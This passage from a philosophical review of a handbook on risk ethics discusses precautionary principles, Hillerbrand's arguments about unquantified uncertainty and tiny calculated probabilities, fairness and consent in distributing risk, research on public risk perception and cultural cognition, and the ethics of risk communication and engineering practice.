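According to Roeser and colleagues' summary, Ahteensuu and Sandin's Handbook chapter distinguishes three ways to understand the precautionary principle, as a rule of choice, a procedural requirement or an epistemic principle. Hillerbrand objects only to rules of choice. A procedural version might require a company to show that a chemical is safe before selling it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists this reversal of the burden of proof among the procedural readings, and standards of evidence among the epistemic ones. An epistemic version might let a regulator accept weaker evidence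 that a chemical is harmful than that it is safe. Neither version requires anyone to spend the whole budget on the worst case, but neither specifies how the government in the example should spend it, so Hillerbrand could say of them what she says of the Rio Declaration.

Some rules of choice are also more moderate than hers. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes one that applies only where a "scientifically plausible mechanism" could lead to a catastrophe. This condition excludes fanciful disasters, but it does not answer her objection about competing claims, since a plausible mechanism can still have a very low probability.

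A rule that uses a range of probabilities, such as Gärdenfors and Sahlin's, does better. If the government considers every probability from 0.1% to 5% reliable enough, preventing the certain harm has a worst expected loss of 60, while preventing the catastrophe has a loss of 50, so it should prevent the catastrophe. If the highest reliable estimate were 3%, the worst expected loss from preventing the certain harm would fall to 40, and the government should do that instead. The rule is cautious, but it still allows other claims to outweigh the catastrophe. However, the choice depends on whether the 5% model is reliable enough to count, and Hillerbrand says scientists can rarely put that sort of judgment into numbers.

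The editors disagreed about the precautionary principle. In 2002, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues defended it against the charge of absolutism, among others, in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*. By 2006 Peterson had published "The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent", which Hillerbrand cites. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, writes that the debate quickly moved on from early scorn for the principle as unclear and impractical. Hillerbrand's criticism of the maximin version still stands, but it does not address much of the later debate.

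### A change of mind between 2008 and 2009

In the 2008 paper, Hillerbrand and Ghil also reject the precautionary principle, mainly because acting and not acting can both have unacceptable results, so the principle may rule out every option. They conclude that people have to use expected utility theory despite the missing probabilities, and fill the gaps with subjective ones. They mention getting these from decision markets, where people bet on what will happen, or from the Delphi method, where experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds. A year later, writing alone, Hillerbrand concluded that the Bayesian method fails for climate change and that maximizing expected utility cannot handle the problem.

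Hillerbrand changed her mind about subjective probabilities, or at least stopped defending a view she had published with a co-author. The rest is closer to a refinement, since the 2008 paper already contains the money comparison and the claim that some uncertainty cannot be put into numbers. That claim fits badly with the advice to use subjective probabilities, and in 2009 she kept the claim and dropped the advice. She did so with some regret, because expected utility can weigh the costs and benefits of people living in different places and at different times, which she thinks precaution cannot do.

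She therefore wanted to modify the theory rather than abandon it. In both texts she assigns the value judgments to people outside the sciences, such as politicians and moral philosophers. She assigns the weighing of costs and benefits to the scientists who make the forecasts, since they know best what their figures leave out. For this weighing, she suggests methods that resemble expected utility but do not need reliable starting probabilities. Her example is Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, in which the support for an event and the support for its opposite need not add up to 100%. The evidence might support "catastrophe" to a degree of 0.1% and "no catastrophe" to a degree of 95%, with 4.9% left uncommitted. This shows uncertainty that a single probability would hide, but someone still has to determine the 4.9%. Hillerbrand does not explain how, and in the Handbook chapter she again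 leaves the solution to future research.

### When the calculated probability is tiny

Her best-known point about model error concerns very rare disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

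P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated probability of a disaster is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening were the argument flawed, the possible flaw adds about one in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the calculated figure.

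Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people had feared that it could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts that must rule on dangerous experiments. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance that even the most reliable human argument is wrong.

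This is compatible with the climate article, even though the formula requires a probability that the argument is flawed. The warning requires only the rough judgment that people make mistakes in far more than one in a billion arguments. Calculating a replacement figure would require much more, including the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the example, if that chance were only one in a million, the possibility of a flaw would add one in a billion to the risk instead of one in a million. The formula shows when not to trust a tiny probability, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty Hillerbrand describes about the true one.

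Hillerbrand has since returned to these problems in her work on epistemic risk, roughly the risk of getting things wrong when forming beliefs. She wrote about it in connection with machine learning in 2021 and computer simulation in 2025.

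## The position that acceptable risk is an ethical and social question

Most contributors to the second half of the Handbook would hold that calculation alone cannot show that a risk is acceptable, even with the probabilities that Hillerbrand finds missing.

The two chemical stores in the earlier example each have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. That figure reflects a choice to count only deaths, and it doesn't show who is in danger. The old design gives one worker a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, while the new one gives each of 100 people living nearby a 1 in 10,000 chance. Roeser and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis compares totals, and here the totals are equal even though the worker's risk is a hundred times any neighbour's. The worker, though, is paid to take the risk and may have agreed to it, while nobody asked the neighbours.

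### Who bears the risk and who answers for it

Fairness seems to favour the new store, while consent seems to favour the old one. Madeleine Hayenhjelm deals with such conflicts in her chapter on the fair distribution of risk. According to Roeser and colleagues, she discusses the problems with giving everyone an equal chance of harm and asks when unequal chances can be fair. One problem with equal chances is that if the town drew lots for the dangerous job, every resident would have the same chance of getting it, but the loser would have to do it against his will.

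Hayenhjelm suggests that unequal risks can be fair if the activity itself is justified, and if consent, precaution and compensation make up for the higher risk that some people bear. For the old store, this might mean that the town needs the chemical, the worker knows the danger and could take another job, the company has made the tank as safe as it reasonably can, and the worker's family will get money if she dies.

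Ibo van de Poel and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist ask who is responsible for a risk. They discuss engineers' duty to reduce it and use traffic safety to distinguish individual from collective responsibility. After a crash, for example, people can blame the driver for speeding or the authority for building a road where a small mistake is fatal. They also discuss the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. If the store leaks, the designer may have relied on the inspector, the inspector on the manager, and the manager on the designer, and the figure of 0.01 deaths does not show whether anyone had the job of preventing them.

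A defender of calculation can include some of this in the sum. The council could count a death twice if the victim never agreed to the risk, which would raise the new store's figure to 0.02 and leave the old one's at 0.01. This is sensible, and it shows that calculations can take account of consent. But the council cannot find the factor of two in any accident record. Calculation alone is therefore still not enough, in a modest sense that many decision theorists would accept, since expected utility theory also takes people's values as given.

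Niklas Möller's *The Concepts of Risk and Safety* (2012) sorts research on risk into scientific, psychological and cultural approaches. Möller also argues that "risk" is a "thick concept", one that describes and evaluates at once, and Roeser and colleagues regard this argument as his distinctive contribution to risk ethics. People who call a man cruel, for example, describe what he does and condemn him for it. "Risk" seems to work in a similar way, since people don't speak of the risk of winning the lottery. Hansson's substitute, "expected damage", doesn't avoid this, because "damage" is also evaluative.

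Some social scientists infer that risks are socially constructed. Möller rejects this, and the comparison with cruelty suggests why. Calling the man cruel expresses a judgment, but whether he beat his dog is a matter of fact.

### Are the public's fears mistakes?

If acceptability depends partly on values, it matters whose values count. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist trace the sociology of risk to experts who tried to explain why the public saw risks differently than they did. The easiest explanation is that the public misjudges the risks.

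In the 1970s the psychologists Kahneman, Tversky and Slovic began to study how people decide under uncertainty, and they found large departures from decision theory among both experts and laypeople. The usual explanation is that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, analytical one, and that the fast one often misleads them. Dylan Evans tested over 6,000 people of all ages, from various countries, on "risk intelligence", the ability to estimate probabilities correctly. If someone with this ability is 70% sure of each of 100 statements, they will be right about roughly 70 of them. Evans found that the ability is rare, though some groups are unusually good at it.

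Some mistakes about risk have nothing to do with values. Suppose that 1% of women at a clinic have a certain cancer, and that a test detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 9 of the 10 with cancer will test positive, and so will about 89 of the 990 without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has only about a 9% chance of having cancer, though many people would guess that she probably has it. Nicolai Bodemer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier advise doctors to use counts like these because patients understand them better than conditional probabilities.

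Feelings can distort estimates too. In a chapter that Roeser and colleagues reprinted, Melissa Finucane describes an experiment in which she and others told people about the benefits of nuclear power, which also changed their estimates of its risk. In the real world, hazards with greater benefits tend to be riskier, but people judge them to be less risky. The effect is much stronger when people have to hurry. They seem to base both judgments on a general feeling of liking or disliking.

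Slovic and his colleagues argue that laypeople understand risk differently from experts, not simply worse, and that experts' measures also rest on partly arbitrary assumptions. Early surveys found that dread was the main influence on whether people accepted a hazard such as pesticides or radiation. Roeser goes further in her own chapter, rejecting the sharp division between emotion and reason and arguing that emotions are judgments of value. Sympathy and compassion, for instance, help people notice that a risk is unfair or takes away someone's autonomy.

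Tsjalling Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder give an example that fits this view. Some people with gluten intolerance reject the idea of a pill that might cure them because it would affect their identity. A doctor who replied that the pill was safe would not have addressed their objection.

Much of this evidence is compatible. Evans measures how well people estimate probabilities, and compassion doesn't help anyone judge whether a tank will explode once in 10,000 years or once in 1,000. An engineer with perfect estimates still can't work out from them whether the neighbours should have had a vote. But people's answers mix probability estimates with moral judgements. If Finucane is right, neighbours who resent the store for good moral reasons will probably also overestimate the chance of an explosion. If they call it "very risky" in a survey, we can't tell which part of that answer is error. One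 way to find out is to give them the engineers' figures and see whether they still object.

### When values change what people believe

That test works only if people accept the figures, and Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* gives reason to doubt that they will. It builds on the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people see risks in whatever threatens their preferred way of life. Kahan places people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. A hierarchical individualist who admires business, for example, has a motive to doubt that industry harms the environment.

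Kahan and colleagues tested the idea on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. They reported the results in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). About 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the subject, so few had an opinion to defend. Of roughly 1,850 people, some received no information and others read a balanced account of the risks and benefits. These are the shares who thought the benefits greater, as estimated from a statistical model of the answers:

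| | No information | Balanced information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical individualists | 61% | 86% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 61% | 23% |

Reading the same text moved the groups' views further apart. This also casts doubt on the "familiarity hypothesis", that people will come to like nanotechnology as they learn about it. Pollsters had found that people who already knew about nanotechnology viewed it more favourably. But Kahan points out that these people also saw less danger in guns, nuclear power and genetically modified food, which reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused. More likely, people who are relaxed about technology hear about new technologies first.

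I don't think the experiment quite shows that values distort beliefs about facts. Whether benefits outweigh risks is partly a question of value, so two readers could agree on every fact in the text and still answer differently.

Another of his experiments, with 500 people, is better evidence. Two groups read a newspaper story with the same scientific findings about global warming. In one version the scientists recommended stricter pollution controls, and in the other they recommended nuclear power. Hierarchical and individualist readers believed the findings more often in the nuclear version, although the recommendation has no bearing on whether the Earth is warming. Kahan concludes that communicators should offer sceptics a solution they like. However, he reports in a footnote that such people were least sceptical in a control group that read about a traffic signal. The nuclear version seems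 to have increased their scepticism less than the pollution-control version did, but it did not reduce it.

These results fit neither explanation of the public's fears well. If people interpret evidence according to their values, more information may not correct their errors. But a false belief about the climate is not a moral insight, whatever values produced it. Kahan thinks there are real facts about risk and that every group has an interest in knowing them. He also thinks it would be foolish to dismiss all beliefs that come from people's cultural identity, because some moral insights depend on that identity.

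According to Roeser and colleagues, Lennart Sjöberg argues that Slovic's model and Douglas and Wildavsky's theory explain only 20% of the variation in risk perception. A model that explains 20% has a correlation of about 0.45 with people's ratings, so it is useful for comparing large groups but poor at predicting one person's view. Sjöberg also complains that Slovic's model includes only one emotion, dread, and that researchers asked people how much dread others felt instead of how much they felt themselves. He would add other factors, including people's general sensitivity to risk and their trust in what science knows.

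This counts against the idea that the public's fears mostly express values. But even if values explain little overall, the experiment on global warming still showed that changing the recommendation changed the answers. Kahan concedes that early questionnaires for cultural theory were unreliable. His own questionnaires work well in American samples, but he suspects they would do badly if simply translated into Swedish or Portuguese.

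Sjöberg also argues that experts see less risk than the public mainly when they are responsible for that risk. He attributes this partly to self-selection (people who fear nuclear power seldom become nuclear engineers) and partly to colleagues who confirm one another's views. An expert's opinion is therefore not always a neutral standard for judging the public's mistakes.

### When is it right to persuade people?

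Anyone who knows how feelings and values affect beliefs can use that knowledge to persuade. Doorn considers this dubious when the aim is only to win support for a risky decision. She therefore criticizes the part on risk perception for ignoring the ethics of risk communication.

The complaint is wrong as it stands, because that part includes Ross Buck and Rebecca Ferrer's chapter "Emotion, Warnings, and the Ethics of Risk Communication". In Roeser and colleagues' summary, Buck and Ferrer dispute the common view that honest communicators stick to facts and that any appeal to emotion is manipulation. Sellers of tobacco and alcohol already appeal to emotions, often more effectively than sober warnings do. Buck and Ferrer argue that ethical communication has to take emotions into account, and they use safe-sex messages as an example.

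But they seem to be asking which methods are fair, whereas Doorn is worried about what the methods are used for. A moving film about HIV protects its viewers, but an equally moving film about a chemical store may serve only the company that wants to build it. If the summary is complete, a narrower version of her criticism still holds.

Kahan comes closer to her worry. In a study of 1,500 Americans, he and his colleagues attributed arguments for and against a vaccine to invented experts, whose photographs and book titles, such as *The War on American Manhood*, hinted at their values. The cultural groups disagreed less when people heard the argument they were inclined to reject from an expert who seemed to share their values, and the argument they favoured from one who did not, than they did with the expected pairing. A health agency could therefore choose spokespeople for their effect on public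 opinion.

Roeser and colleagues report that Kahan finds this ethically dubious and prefers a debate with a range of viewpoints. Kahan is less blunt in the preprint of his chapter, but says that managing cultural influences raises "a host of complicated moral questions". His preference for a mixed debate is easy to defend, because the debate will still work if the organizers tell the audience why they invited speakers with different values. An agency that picked a spokesman because he looked conservative would probably not want to disclose that reason.

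### Experts who are asked for certainty

Public bodies also have to decide what to do with expert advice. Marjolein van Asselt and Ellen Vos describe an "uncertainty paradox" in the European Union's regulation of risk, in which people acknowledge that the science is uncertain but still expect scientists to provide certainty. Some of their cases involve the European Food Safety Authority. Such a body might find no sign that a new food is harmful but add that nobody has studied its long-term effects. If officials pass on only the finding, the public hears that the food is safe. Van Asselt and Vos call the unwillingness to produce or admit such doubts "uncertainty intolerance". They also see a tendency to equate uncertainty with risk. This is also a mistake, because the lack of a long-term study is not evidence of harm and does not show how probable harm is.

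Hillerbrand's argument about unquantified uncertainty suggests that scientists should publish their doubts along with their estimates, but it doesn't settle who should then decide. Val Dusek criticizes the assumption that experts should decide. He traces it to Plato and Francis Bacon and sees it today in the many committees and corporate departments that issue risk assessments. He wants other approaches to supplement risk analysis, not replace it.

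Claudia Basta's chapter discusses a plan to store carbon dioxide underground at Barendrecht, in the Netherlands. Basta considers it both incorrect and dangerous to label local opposition to such a plan "not in my backyard", which implies that residents think the project is fine as long as it goes somewhere else. Residents may doubt that the models suit carbon dioxide, as Riesch does, or they may ask why their town should carry a risk for the whole country. Geologists can help with the doubt about the models, but they have no special authority on whether the arrangement is fair.

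Even when residents have a say, somebody has to choose who speaks for them. Kahan's results also suggest that a public debate can divide people further if they see it as a contest between cultural groups.

### Practical wisdom

Two of the Handbook's editors, Hillerbrand and Roeser (2016), took the ethical position further in *Towards a Third 'Practice Turn'*. They describe how social scientists began to study technology as a social phenomenon, and how philosophers later began to study what engineers do in practice. They now want philosophers to work with engineers and change that practice.

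In a German paper, *Von einer dritten empirischen Wende in der Technikethik*, Hillerbrand (2016) explains how this might work. She recommends "value-sensitive design", in which a team goes back and forth between ethical analysis, research on users and others affected, and technical work. Asking people what they want is not enough, she says, because people accept many things that fall short of moral standards. The council had to choose between two finished designs, but a team that had thought about the worker and the neighbours from the start might have proposed several small tanks, none large enough to harm anyone outside the fence.

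Her main argument is that nobody can first describe a technology neutrally and evaluate it afterwards. One reason is that engineers use thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, such as "risk", "safety" and "sustainability". The other reason comes from a debate in the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis, because the evidence they should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need only state how probable the hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. In 2000 Heather Douglas answered that values also affect how scientists arrive at that probability.

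Suppose a toxicologist screens 1,000 chemicals, 100 of which are harmful. One test catches 95 of the harmful ones but gives false alarms for 180 harmless ones. Another catches 80 but gives 9 false alarms. To choose between them, she has to decide whether missing 15 more harmful chemicals is worse than wrongly suspecting 171 more harmless ones.

Jeffrey's side can answer that a scientist should publish both error rates and let others choose. This works for one test, but hardly for a large model that contains hundreds of such choices. Even so, it doesn't follow that the same people should describe risks and evaluate them. Hillerbrand warns that thick concepts can make value judgments look like plain descriptions, and closer teamwork could make those judgments harder to spot. In her climate articles, she had left the value judgments to politicians and moral philosophers. By 2016 she wanted engineers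 to have some ethical expertise, because no society could put an ethicist on every project without greatly slowing technical progress.

She thinks engineers most need phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. She describes it as the ability and willingness to recognize that a situation raises a moral question and to fit general rules, such as the precautionary principle, to the case. Engineers could learn it through role play, stories and practical experience, much as medical students in Germany learn ethics. Hillerbrand and Roeser add that emotions and art can be sources of moral reflection. A novel about the neighbours, for example, might make a designer think of them earlier than a table of expected deaths would.

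This adds to the Handbook's arguments by specifying who should raise the ethical questions and when. It is less helpful about what the answers should be. Phronesis aims at the good by definition, so anyone who judges badly lacks it, but that does not help two engineers who disagree and both believe they have it. Relying on emotions has the same weakness, since disgust at a minority can feel as convincing as compassion for a victim. Finucane reports Roeser's view that people need emotions to correct immoral emotions, but they would still have to know which emotions to trust.

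Researchers could test whether engineers recognize a moral question by giving trained and untrained engineers the early plans of technologies that later caused harm, and counting who notices the problem. The engineers' answers to moral questions are harder to test, but an engineer can ask whether she would approve the old store if she had to work in it, and whether she would believe the same evidence if it supported a policy she disliked. Many of the readers in Kahan's experiment on global warming would have failed that last check. Two careful people can pass all these checks and still disagree about whether a worker's consent makes up for a risk a hundred times her neighbours'. Hillerbrand does not offer virtue as a substitute for regulation, and in a case like this the town would still need a rule or a vote.
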